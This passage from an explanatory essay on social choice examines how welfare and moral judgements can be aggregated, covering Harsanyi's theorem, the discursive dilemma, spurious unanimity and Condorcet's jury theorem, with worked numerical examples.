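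| Outcome | Welfare | Total welfare | VNM utilities | Total VNM utility |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Equal | 36 and 36 | 72 | 6 and 6 | 12 |
| Unequal | 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 and 0 | 10 |

A classical utilitarian chooses the unequal outcome, but an observer who adds up VNM utilities chooses the equal one and still meets all of Harsanyi's premises. She is closer to a prioritarian, who gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off.

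*The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) describes a related objection from the economist John Weymark's 1991 survey of the debate. The axioms of expected utility theory concern only how people rank lotteries, and many sets of numbers represent the same ranking. For example, if we take the average VNM utility each person gets from a lottery and square it, the new numbers still rank the lotteries in the same order, as long as the utilities are nonnegative. Harsanyi's observer would then add up the square roots of these numbers instead of the numbers themselves. Weymark concluded that nothing of ethical significance follows from the sum being linear.

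Fleurbaey and Mongin nevertheless defend Harsanyi. They begin with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and assume he can extend this ranking to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's premises. They prove that, if people's welfare levels can vary independently enough, his welfare numbers must be VNM utilities. Any other observer who meets the premises must then use a weighted sum of the same numbers. The weights may be unequal, so the result falls short of classical utilitarianism.

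A critic would resist the assumption about lotteries. In the example above, suppose a coin toss gives one of the two people 100 and the other 0. Each would rather have 36 for certain, since the toss gives her an average VNM utility of only 5, so Pareto requires ranking the equal outcome above the toss. But the utilitarian ranks both possible results of the toss above the equal outcome, so under expected utility theory he must rank the toss higher, which violates Pareto. If people like this are possible, a utilitarian has to give up one of Harsanyi's premises or his own measure of welfare.

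Greaves thinks the critics assume too much when they treat welfare as a quantity with its own scale. Before decision theory, she argues, words like "well-being" didn't single out one numerical measure, so there was no precise quantity for Harsanyi to confuse with VNM utility. He gave the word a precise meaning and then showed that utilitarianism, in that sense, follows from his premises. She calls the critique "a semantic storm in a teacup". On her view, the welfare figures in the table need some justification before they count against him. She seems right about the words, but the choice of scale still matters because it determines how much inequality utilitarianism allows.

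### Can we add up moral judgements instead?

Harsanyi meant his theorem for interests, but its mathematics would work just as well for moral judgements. A doctor might judge that a 70% chance of saving the sickest patient is morally as good as saving the youngest for certain. If every resident ranked lotteries on moral grounds, and the rankings met Harsanyi's premises, the town's ranking would have to follow a weighted sum of their "moral utilities". Rabinowicz would reject the third premise here, since he denies that strong Pareto is reasonable for value judgements. Even if we accept it, we still need a way to set the weights.

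When utility numbers measure welfare, facts about people's lives might determine them. Adler doubts that there are any such facts about moral views. He considers how to combine the moral preferences of idealised advisers, and asks what their moral utility numbers could measure. The counterpart of a difference in well-being would be a difference in "moral satisfaction", which isn't part of ordinary moral talk. He says it would be weird to tell Ron to give his money to Oxfam rather than Greenpeace because preventing hunger makes a bigger difference to his moral satisfaction. It would be just as odd to say that a law on factory farming leaves Phyllis, who believes in animal rights, morally better off than Francine, who doesn't.

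Adler's further claim that moral goodness has an order but no degrees goes too far. People readily say that murder is *much* worse than theft, and gambles like the doctor's offer a way to measure such differences within one person's moral view. His objection is much stronger against comparing different people's views. If the doctor judges A much better than B and a nurse judges B slightly better than A, we can't settle the disagreement by finding out which of them would be more satisfied.

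A town could avoid the comparison by giving everyone the same range, with 0 for the option each person thinks worst and 1 for the best. The residents would then have an equal say because the town had decided that they should, but the result would depend on which options were on the list. Suppose the doctor gives A 1 and B 0, and the nurse gives A 0 and B 1, so the options tie. Someone then proposes C, which the doctor places halfway between A and B, and the nurse places as far below A as A is below B. The nurse's scores become 1 for B, 0.5 for A and 0 for C. A now beats B by 1.5 to 1, although neither person has changed their mind about A and B. The method therefore violates independence, much as the Borda count does.

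### Counting some people twice

Many utilitarians measure welfare by how far people get what they want, and people's wants include moral and political ones. In 1977 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that this can count some people twice. He distinguished personal preferences, which are about what people get themselves, from external preferences, which are about what others get.

Suppose two patients equally want the last dose of a medicine, and each one's wish counts for 1. Four neighbours are fond of the first patient, and each one's wish that he get the dose counts for 0.25, so he wins by 2 to 1. His good has been counted once through his own wish and again through his neighbours' wishes, and the patient with fewer friends loses as a result. Prejudice makes the problem worse, because a majority's wish that a despised minority should have less would count as a reason to give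 it less.

The utilitarian can reply by excluding external preferences. On Adler's account, satisfying a preference makes someone better off only if she would have that preference when rational, well informed and self-interested. The neighbours' wishes fail this test, so the patients tie again.

Harsanyi's filter in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* is less strict. It excludes mistaken preferences, such as a pneumonia patient's wish for a drug that won't work, and spurious ones, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands. But he regards altruistic desires as genuine, because parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children's happiness, not the feeling of having helped. A utilitarian who adopts this account needs a further filter to answer Dworkin.

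A filter that strict also removes moral judgements. The shopkeeper's judgement that it would be fairer not to build the road is a view about how everyone fares. If the utilitarian counts it as one of her preferences, he faces Dworkin's objection, and if he filters it out, it doesn't affect the result. A town that counts only judgements avoids the double counting, because it doesn't add them to anybody's interests, but it still has to deal with prejudice, since the belief that some people deserve less is also a moral judgement.

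### Weighing moral theories

The nearest thing to a utilitarian sum of moral views comes from work on moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when you don't know which moral theory is right. Each theory *t* gives an action *a* a score *t*(*a*), its "choiceworthiness". You multiply each score by your credence in the theory, *c*(*t*), and add up the results. The action's expected choiceworthiness is therefore

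*EC*(*a*) = Σ *c*(*t*) × *t*(*a*).

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, apply the same formula to groups, replacing one person's credence in a theory with the share of people who support it. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. Suppose 60% of people support utilitarianism, which scores the left room 1 and the right room 0. The other 40% support a duty to rescue anyone in immediate danger, which scores the left room 0 and the right room 3. The left room's expected choiceworthiness is 0.6 and the right room's is 1.2, so the minority's view prevails.

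It wins only because the duty's advantage is three units and utilitarianism's is one. If we halved the duty's scores, the rooms would tie. Adler's question about whose units are larger therefore applies to theories as well as people.

Szabo and Modgil argue that the weights should also depend on the circumstances. The robot has little time or computing power, so its forecast of how many lives the insulin would save is unreliable. They therefore reduce the weight of utilitarianism for that room only. They then prove that letting the weights vary between actions can violate weak Pareto. Their example compares act utilitarianism, under which an agent calculates the consequences of each act, with two-level utilitarianism, under which the agent normally follows rules and calculates only when the rules fail.

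| Theory | Left room: score | Left room: weight | Right room: score | Right room: weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted sum | 2.2 | – | 2.61 | – |

Both theories score the left room higher, but the right room ranks higher overall because two-level utilitarianism gives both rooms higher scores than the other theory does, and most of its weight falls on the right room. If each theory's weight were the same for both rooms, the left room would be ahead by exactly one unit, whatever the weights were.

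Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup reverses in the overall average because the subgroups have different weights. They take the violation to show the limits of methods that ignore context, and don't regard it as a defect. But it is hard to defend as a way of representing people's moral views, since the robot would go to the room that supporters of both theories ranked lower. If a forecast is unreliable, one could revise the score that depends on it instead of shifting weight to another theory. The theories might then disagree about the rooms, but the group would never overrule a view they shared.

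### Multiplying instead of adding

A rule that multiplies the scores doesn't need a common unit. The mathematician John Nash proposed this rule for bargaining in 1950, and Chapman recommends it for moral aggregation, where the scores are for values such as efficiency, liberty and equality. Chapman compares three options, N, O and P, and then doubles every score on the first scale, which doubles each option's product and leaves the ranking unchanged.

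| Option | Scores | Sum | Product | Sum after doubling | Product after doubling |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| N | 6, 10, 2 | 18 | 120 | 24 | 240 |
| O | 1, 10, 9 | 20 | 90 | 21 | 180 |
| P | 8, 4, 3 | 15 | 96 | 23 | 192 |

Doubling one scale changes the option with the largest sum from O to N, but N has the largest product before and after. Multiplying one person's or one value's scores by a constant multiplies every option's product by the same constant, so their order can't change. This answers the part of Adler's objection about the size of people's units.

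The product depends on where each scale has its zero, as Chapman acknowledges. In the road case, if we measure welfare from a point two units below the status quo, x gives 5, 1 and 1, with a product of 5, and y gives 2, 2 and 2, with a product of 8. The product rule selects y, the option everyone judged fairer. If we measure from ten units below, the products are 1,053 for x and 1,000 for y, so the rule selects x. Bargainers can use the status quo as their zero because that is what they get if talks fail, but it is much less clear what zero would mean on a scale of moral views.

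*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested which rule matches people's intuitions. Adults in the United States imagined that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. The proposals would shorten waits or journeys, lengthen lives, or cut the cost of a visit, by 1, 51 or 101 units for each group. In one scenario, one proposal saved one group $1 per visit and the other two groups $101 each, while another saved all three groups $51. The unequal proposal has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the equal one has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

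Participants chose the "best compromise". One group saw a chart in which area represented the sum, one saw a chart in which volume represented the product, one saw both charts, and one saw neither. Each group had 102 participants and gave 216 answers to scenarios where the rules disagreed.

| Charts shown | Chose the larger product | Chose the larger sum | Chose the remaining proposal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
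| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) | 25 (12%) |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) | 33 (15%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) | 34 (16%) |
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) | 63 (29%) |

The product won in every condition, and its lead was largest with the area chart, which should have helped the sum. The answers without charts are weaker evidence, because many participants were probably struggling with the numbers. In scenarios where both rules favoured the same proposal, only 56 of 132 of these answers (42%) picked it, against 33% for random guessing.

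The product also did better than a rule that favours the worst-off group and one that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the sum. But the word "compromise" may have encouraged people to look for a proposal that gave every group something. The rules disagree less often than the experiment might suggest. Moore and colleagues found a conflict in only 162 of the 19,657 scenarios they could have built from those three amounts, and in 17% of scenarios with amounts drawn at random between 1 and 101.

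The participants were making moral judgements about how to combine other people's interests, and most rejected the utilitarian sum. A utilitarian could reply, as he did to the three residents, that the majority is wrong. The study didn't test how people would combine conflicting moral views, where the numbers would have to stand for something other than dollars, days or years of life.

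## What happens when a group votes on moral reasons as well as conclusions?

People usually have reasons for their moral judgements, but a ranking or a score leaves the reasons out. Suppose the manager of the town's clinic held back a delivery of medicine for a week to check it for faults, and a patient's condition got worse. A panel of three residents has to judge what she did. All three accept the same principle: the delay was wrong if it caused serious harm she could have avoided, and otherwise it wasn't.

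| Resident | Was the harm serious? | Was it avoidable? | Was the delay wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each resident applies the principle correctly, but the majority's answers violate it. By two votes to one, the panel finds that the harm was serious, that it was avoidable, and that the delay wasn't wrong. A vote on the last question alone would have hidden this inconsistency, as well as the fact that residents 2 and 3 disagree on both of the other questions.

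In 1986, the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this pattern in courts, where a defendant may be liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Philip Pettit named the pattern the discursive dilemma because it can arise in any group that reasons from premises to a conclusion.

Majority votes can conflict even when the residents don't share a principle. Suppose they vote on whether the delay caused avoidable serious harm, whether such harm would make it wrong, and whether it was wrong. One resident says yes to all three, one accepts only the principle, and one accepts only the claim about harm. A majority again accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects the conclusion.

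### Why no rule avoids the problem

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge two independent propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation. No aggregation rule meets all four of these conditions:

1. **Universal domain:** the rule gives a result for every possible profile of rational individual judgements.
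2. **Collective rationality:** the group's own judgements are always rational.
3. **Anonymity:** swapping who holds which view changes nothing.
4. **Systematicity:** the verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts it, and in the same way for every proposition.

"Rational" here means complete (accepting each proposition or its negation), consistent (never accepting both) and deductively closed (accepting any listed proposition that follows from those accepted).

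The panel is enough to prove the theorem for three people. Suppose P means "the harm was serious" and Q means "the harm was avoidable", so "P and Q" means the delay was wrong. Two residents accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both". By anonymity it doesn't matter which two residents accept a proposition, and by systematicity it doesn't matter which proposition they accept, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has not accepted "not both", so completeness commits it to "P and Q", which implies P, a proposition it has not accepted.

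For larger odd-numbered groups, we can add residents in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. An even-numbered group can split equally between "P and Q" and its negation, and the conditions then force the group to accept both of those propositions or neither.

Any two majorities share at least one member, so they can't support two contradictory statements unless that member is inconsistent. But three majorities need not have a member in common, so they can support three statements that can't all be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, majority voting can produce a contradiction exactly when the statements voted on include three or more that can't all be true, but would be consistent if any one were dropped. Two moral premises and the denial of their conclusion are such a set.

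Systematicity is the easiest condition to doubt. Mongin (2008), in *Factoring out the impossibility of logical aggregation*, imagines a society of two people who disagree about balancing the budget, where the society sides with the first person. If each person gives the same answer about legalising marijuana as about the budget, systematicity requires the society to side with the first person again. Independence is weaker because it lets a group treat the two questions differently. But it still stops the group from considering why its members accept a proposition, even though their answers to other questions may include their reasons. Mongin would keep independence only for the basic premises, because the list of propositions contains no further reasons for them.

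### Four ways out

Groups do reach verdicts, so they must give something up. The table applies four procedures to the panel.

| Procedure | Verdict on the delay | What the panel gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Decide by premises | Wrong | The majority's view of the conclusion |
| Decide by conclusion | Not wrong | Any collective view of the reasons |
| Choose the closest set of judgements | Tied | Independence and, in this case, a definite answer |
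| Require more than two-thirds | None | Completeness |

If the panel decides by premises, it votes on the harm and on whether it was avoidable, then deduces the rest. This can give the manager a coherent explanation, but somebody has to decide which questions are the premises. A resident might be more certain that a careful safety check isn't wrong than about what the manager could have avoided, and so reason backwards from the verdict. Residents can also gain by voting insincerely. Resident 2, who thinks the delay wasn't wrong, can secure that verdict by pretending to think the harm was minor.

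If the panel votes only on the conclusion, it clears the manager without giving a reason. That may be enough to close the case, but the next manager with a suspect delivery won't know whether the panel excused the delay because it did little harm or because nobody could have prevented the harm.

The third procedure extends the Kemeny rule from rankings to judgements. The Hamming distance between two sets of judgements is the number of propositions that are in exactly one of them. Here we count the questions on which they differ, which is simpler and halves every distance without changing which set is closest. Four sets of answers respect the panel's principle. Each resident's own set has a total distance of 4 (0 from itself and 2 from each of the others), while answering no to everything has a total of 5. The residents' own sets therefore tie. One includes the judgement that the delay was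 wrong, and the other two include the judgement that it wasn't.

Rabinowicz reports an objection from Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins that Hamming distance can count one disagreement twice. Residents 1 and 2 agree that the harm was serious, so they disagree about wrongness only because they disagree about whether the harm was avoidable, but the measure counts two differences. If we count only the premises, resident 1's answers have a total distance of 2, compared with 3 for each of the other residents' answers and 4 for answering no to everything. The panel then judges the delay wrong, as it does when it decides by premises. A panel that uses distance therefore still has to choose between premises and conclusions when it decides what to count.

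The fourth procedure accepts a proposition only if more than two-thirds of the group support it. When the conflict involves three statements, this keeps the group consistent, because any three majorities of that size share at least one member. A panel of three would have to be unanimous, so the panel settles none of its questions. In a group of 100, a proposition needs 67 votes. Suppose 67 people think the harm was serious, 67 think it was avoidable, and 34 think both. The group accepts the two premises but reaches no verdict on the conclusion. If it draws the conclusion from the premises anyway, it declares the delay wrong with the support of only 34 people.

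Majority voting also stays consistent if an odd number of people happen to hold views that let them stand in a line where, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The person in the middle then agrees with the majority on every question. List and Pettit suggest that discussion might bring a group closer to this pattern, though they note doubts about whether it does. The panel can't form such a line, because the first two questions put residents 3 and 2 at opposite ends, and resident 1, left in the middle, is the only person who thinks the delay was wrong.

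### A conclusion that everyone rejects

When a conclusion depends on three premises, voting on the premises can produce a conclusion that every member of the group rejects. List and Pettit describe workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device, such as a guard against electrocution. They agree to give up the rise only if the danger is serious, the device is effective, and the loss of pay is bearable.

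| Question | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is the device effective? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the loss of pay bearable? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should they give up the pay rise? | No | No | No | No |

Each premise passes by two votes to one, and accepting them all commits the workers to a sacrifice that all three oppose. Minimising the total distance from the workers' answers avoids this. Answering yes to every question differs from each worker's answers on two questions, for a total distance of 6, whereas adopting any one worker's answers gives a total of 4.

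Imposing the sacrifice would be perverse if the workers were only saying what they want. But if they are judging what they ought to do, there is some case for it, because each worker's objection has failed to convince the other two. Still, no worker accepts all three premises, so the company would be acting on an argument that none of its owners believes. Whether that is worse than ignoring the votes on the premises depends on how much weight the unanimous "no" deserves.

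### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016, written in 1997) argues that a unanimous preference can deserve very little weight when people hold it for conflicting reasons. He calls such unanimity spurious. His example is a poor country, L, whose people all want a bridge to T, their fast-growing neighbour. Some expect goods and techniques from T to end a way of life they consider backward. The rest love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience without threatening it.

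An outside observer who ranks the bridge above no bridge needs a reason, and on Mongin's account a bare preference doesn't provide one. The observer therefore has to rely on the people's reasons, which conflict. The Pareto condition doesn't determine which reasons to adopt. The observer may still decide to support the bridge, but the unanimity doesn't require it.

Some invented figures show how much the agreement can hide. Suppose the two groups are the same size, their values are on a common scale, and having no bridge is worth 0.

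| Group | Chance of an influx from T | Value of an influx | Value of a bridge without one | Expected value of the bridge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Modernisers | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Traditionalists | 0.1 | −30 | 10 | 6 |
| Average of both | 0.5 | −10 | 5 | −2.5 |

Both groups favour the bridge, but an observer who averages their beliefs and their values separately rejects it.

In Mongin's second version, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. "Cynics" welcome the first effect and regret the second, and "sentimentalists" feel the reverse, but each group thinks the good outweighs the bad. This version is less convincing because, if each group adds up the values of the two effects, an observer who averages those values will still support the bridge, since the average of two positive totals is positive. Mongin would reply that averaging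 requires a principle beyond the Pareto condition.

The workers' unanimous "no" is spurious in the same way, since each of them relies on an objection that the other two reject. Mongin later traced the impossibility of aggregating judgements to such cases. Suppose three residents agree that the clinic's manager broke at least one of three duties, but each names a different one. A majority then rejects each charge, though everyone accepts that at least one is true. Mongin proves that, for suitably connected lists of propositions, a rule must be a dictatorship if it preserves unanimity on every proposition and respects independence on the basic premises. If the rule has to preserve unanimity only on the basic premises, the group can vote on those by majority and deduce the rest, which supports deciding by premises even in the workers' case.

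Agreement can mislead even when people have the same kind of reason. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn that is mostly black and put it back. Each then tells an observer whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who draws white will say odd, because the other person probably drew black. If both say odd, the observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is two and both are wrong.

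### When agreement on the verdict is enough

People often have to act together without agreeing on the reasons. The three residents might all agree that the clinic should pay the patient's costs, one because the delay was wrong, another because the patient is poor, and the third because payment would restore trust in the clinic. The patient then gets the money, and none of the residents has to act against her own judgement.

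Mongin leaves room for this reply. He distinguishes the Pareto condition from democratic sovereignty, the principle that political decisions are legitimate only if they come from the people. Voters can unanimously elect a president whom some of them don't prefer, and the choice is still legitimate. He thinks spurious agreement probably poses some difficulty for democratic sovereignty, but not enough to call it into question. The people of L may therefore be entitled to their bridge even if their agreement gives an outsider no reason to think the bridge is a good idea.

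The reply works when the group needs only a decision, but it is weaker when the group has to explain itself or decide later cases consistently. If the next patient is rich, the second resident's reason for paying no longer applies. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere, and its earlier votes bear on that decision even if its members had different reasons for them.

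### Are preferences a special case of judgements?

A ranking can be written as a set of judgements. In the medicine example, the three people ranked the policies A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B.

| Person | "A ranks above B" | "B ranks above C" | "A ranks above C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers have the same pattern as the clinic panel's, with transitivity in place of the moral principle. List and Pettit used this translation to compare their theorem with Arrow's in a 2004 sequel with the same main title, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. They treated neither theorem as a trivial corollary of the other. Franz Dietrich and List later proved a more general theorem about judgements, which uses independence instead of systematicity and implies Arrow's result for rankings without ties.

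In *From Preferences to Judgments and Back*, Grossi shows that the translation also works in reverse. He first treats a preference as an "if–then" statement in a logic that allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The statement "if y, then x" is true when y ranks no higher than x. He then turns judgements into preferences by ranking every accepted proposition at 1 and every rejected one at 0, with restrictions that preserve the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Since each problem can be a special case of the other, the mathematics doesn't show that preferences are really judgements.

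Rabinowicz objects that the translation used by Dietrich and List, and by List and Pettit, turns preferences into value judgements. We could avoid the objection by translating the mother's preference as "I prefer B", but then a neighbour who says "I prefer A" wouldn't contradict her, and the group would have no common proposition to judge.

Arrow's theorem still holds despite the objection, since it doesn't depend on what the rankings are about. But a reason for combining judgements in a certain way may not be a reason for combining wants. Rabinowicz accepts the translation when the inputs are value rankings, and uses it himself. If the three people in the medicine example are ranking the policies by moral value, each has made three connected judgements, and the group's cycle is a discursive dilemma.

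## Is a majority's moral judgement evidence that it is right?

Suppose a large majority of the town judges that the clinic's manager was wrong to delay the medicine. A visitor who knows nothing about the case might take the majority's judgement as a reason to believe the same, much as she would trust ten witnesses over one. On this epistemic reading of voting, the delay was either wrong or not wrong before anyone voted, and the votes are evidence of which it was. An aggregation rule is good if it usually gives the right answer. Responsiveness to the members and closeness to their views matter only if they make the right answer more likely.

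### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting majorities is a theorem from the same essay of 1785 in which Condorcet described his voting cycle. It makes three assumptions:

1. The question has two possible answers, one of which is correct.
2. Every voter has the same chance of choosing the correct answer. This chance, her competence, is above one half but below 1.
3. Voters err independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

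According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

If three residents judge independently, each with a competence of 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. As the group grows, the majority becomes more likely to be right if each member's competence is above 0.5, and more likely to be wrong if it is below 0.5.

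| Competence of each voter | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.98 |
| 0.51 | 0.515 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.02 |

These are the chances before anyone votes. Afterwards, they depend on the margin. With a competence of 0.6, each vote for an answer multiplies its odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against it divides them by 1.5. If both answers were equally likely at first, a vote of 51 to 50 leaves odds of 1.5 to 1, which is no better than asking one resident. A vote of 60 to 41 gives odds of 1.5¹⁹, more than 2,000 to 1. A resident who voted with the 41 would have to conclude she is almost certainly mistaken. Few people would give up a moral conviction that quickly, and those who wouldn't may have good reasons to doubt the assumptions.

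### Is there a correct answer?

Rabinowicz points out that the theorem applies to value judgements only if they can be true or false (or at least correct or incorrect) independently of the vote, and if people can be competent at making them. Condorcet thought both conditions could hold. He devised the theorem to help combine value rankings, so applying it to moral judgements fits its original purpose.

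In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) also assume an independent fact for the group to find, but their examples are facts like the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moral fact needn't resemble those. Perhaps the town's deepest principles imply an answer about the delay that nobody has fully worked out, and a vote could be evidence of that answer too. But the theorem doesn't apply to an answer that the vote itself creates, because the majority would then be right however badly its members judged.

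In *An Epistemic Conception of Democracy* (1986), the philosopher Joshua Cohen defended the epistemic reading against Riker's attack on the will of the people. His account has three parts: a standard of correct decisions that doesn't depend on the vote, voters who express beliefs about that standard instead of personal preferences, and a willingness to revise those beliefs in light of what others believe. If Cohen is right, a voting cycle, like conflicting testimony, makes the correct answer harder to find but doesn't show that there isn't one.

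### Do people do better than chance?

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on a competition at an agricultural fair, where about 800 people had guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. Galton could check the crowd's competence against the ox's measured weight, but nobody can check moral judgements that way, because any answer key would consist of somebody's moral judgements.

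People are unlikely to do worse than a coin toss when judging whether cruelty or promise-breaking is wrong. Anyone who thinks they do has to explain why her own judgement is an exception. But towns seldom vote on such easy questions. Majorities in many societies once accepted slavery, and they were wrong however large they were.

A good record isn't enough to show competence either. Suppose 90% of residents side with a local official whatever she has done, and officials do wrong in one case out of ten. These residents reach the right verdict 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Yet the majority would clear the official whether or not she was guilty, so its verdict is not evidence of her innocence. The theorem requires people to do better than chance whichever answer is correct.

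People can also be competent about the reasons for a verdict without being competent about the verdict. Suppose the manager's delay caused harm that was both serious and avoidable, and each resident has an independent 0.6 chance of recognising each of these facts. A resident then has only a 0.36 chance of recognising both and judging the delay wrong. If 101 such residents vote on the conclusion, a majority finds the delay wrong about 0.2% of the time. If they vote on the two premises and deduce the conclusion, they reach the correct verdict about 96% of the time. If the manager had done nothing wrong, both procedures would very probably clear her. This difference in accuracy is a better argument for deciding by premises than the wish for a coherent explanation, but it holds only if people are competent on the premises the group has chosen.

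### When everyone makes the same mistake

People who went to the same schools and read the same newspapers tend to make the same moral mistakes. Dietrich and List prove a theorem that assumes people make errors independently, but they call its assumptions "very unrealistic" because people share evidence and influence one another.

Their remedy is to include the shared influences in the description of the situation. Given both the truth and the residents' common upbringing, the remaining errors may well be independent. But some upbringings are misleading, so we can no longer assume that people are more likely to be right than wrong in every situation. Dietrich and List assume only a tendency to competence, meaning that for every ε, a competence of ½ + ε is at least as likely as one of ½ − ε. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but their chance of being right approaches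 1 only if people are competent in every situation.

Suppose the town's moral traditions help on 80% of questions, where each resident has a 0.6 probability of judging correctly, and mislead on the other 20%, where that probability is 0.4.

| Questions | One resident | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 | Limit for huge groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Traditions help | 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Traditions mislead | 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.02 | 0 |
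| All questions | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.8 |

A huge town would split about 60 to 40 on both kinds of question, so our visitor can't tell from the votes which kind she is looking at. She should be 80% confident in the majority, however many people voted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* distinguishes the hypothesis that larger groups are more reliable from the hypothesis that huge groups are infallible. Only the first is believable for moral questions, and it is true only on average, because each extra resident makes the majority less reliable where the traditions mislead.

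Adding more voters with the same upbringing would make the majority almost no more reliable, but adding voters with a different one could help a lot. If three large towns have unrelated traditions, each reliable on 80% of questions, a majority of the towns is right with probability 0.896. On the epistemic reading, the town therefore has a reason to consult outsiders, even though they would make its panel less representative of its own population. The effect of discussion is less certain, since it can correct people's mistakes or spread them.

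### More than two answers

In 2001 Christian List and the political theorist Robert Goodin extended Condorcet's theorem to plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins. Their version requires each voter to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, which is possible even if voters are right less than half the time.

Suppose treating the sickest first (A) is the best of the town's three policies, and each resident picks it with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.3. If the policy with the most votes wins and a lottery breaks ties, three residents choose A with probability 0.424, and a thousand choose it with probability above 0.999. But if the organisers ask the same people "Is A the best policy?", 60% will tend to say no, and the majority of a thousand will almost certainly be wrong. In LMU's *How groups make good decisions*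 (2026), List stresses that size alone doesn't make a group intelligent, and that the structure of the questions matters.

Dietrich and List recommend taking the median answer to questions whose answers come in degrees, such as how serious a wrong the manager committed. They count a person as competent if her chance of overestimating the right answer and her chance of underestimating it are each below one half. A resident who is exactly right 30% of the time, too harsh 35% of the time and too lenient 35% of the time is competent by this definition. If residents like this err independently, the median of three answers is exactly right with probability 0.44, and the median of 101 with probability above 0.99.

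The median also discourages exaggeration, which would make the votes unreliable as evidence. Under averaging, a resident who finds her neighbours too lenient can pull the result towards her own view by giving a harsher grade than she believes is right, but under the median she can't. The drawback is that the medians may contradict one another when three or more questions are logically connected. Dietrich and List prove that no rule can prevent such manipulation if it accepts all consistent ballots, always gives a consistent result, treats voters equally, and is neutral between any two sets of judgements that divide the group. If people were independent and competent on every question, contradictions would at least become rare in large groups, because the group's judgements would approach the truth, which is consistent.

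### Finding the true ranking

Condorcet himself was concerned with rankings. He assumed that nobody's ranking contains ties, that every voter is equally competent on every pair of options, and that each voter's errors are independent of one another and of everyone else's. From this he argued that the ranking most likely to be true is the one that pairwise majorities support, but he had no satisfactory answer for when those majorities form a cycle. Peyton Young supplied one in 1988 by looking for the ranking that would make the actual ballots most probable.

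If each comparison is right with probability *p*, then the probability of the ballots given a particular true ranking is proportional to *p* raised to the number of comparisons that agree with that ranking, times (1 − *p*) raised to the number that disagree. The ranking that makes the ballots most probable is therefore the one with the fewest disagreements, which is the Kemeny ranking. This means the Kemeny rule is a way of estimating the truth as well as a way of representing people's views.

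The panel of seven from the medicine example had 8 disagreements with the ranking B, C, A and 10 with each of its two nearest rivals. With *p* at 0.6, the ballots are 1.5², or 2.25, times as probable if B, C, A is true as they are if either rival is true. If all six rankings without ties were equally likely beforehand, B, C, A has a 38% chance of being true given these ballots. The whole town has the same proportions of opinion but 100 times as many people, so the gap grows to 200 disagreements and the ratio to about 10³⁵. Nobody should be that sure of a rationing policy because of 700 ballots. The figure is absurdly high because the calculation assumes that 700 neighbours form their judgements independently.

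Other models of error favour other rules. Pivato (2011), in *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, shows that a rule picks the most probable answer under some model of error if and only if it is a scoring rule, in which each ballot gives points to the possible results and the result with the most points wins. To choose a rule on this basis, the town would need to know how people make mistakes about morality, and it has no record of past mistakes to study.

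Rabinowicz proposes judging a rule by more than its chance of finding the true ranking. A false ranking can be nearly right or very wrong, so he also considers the expected distance between the rule's ranking and the truth. This is the average of its distances from every possible ranking, weighted by each one's probability of being the true one. Distance here is the number of pairs that two rankings order differently. The ranking most likely to be true does not always have the smallest expected distance.

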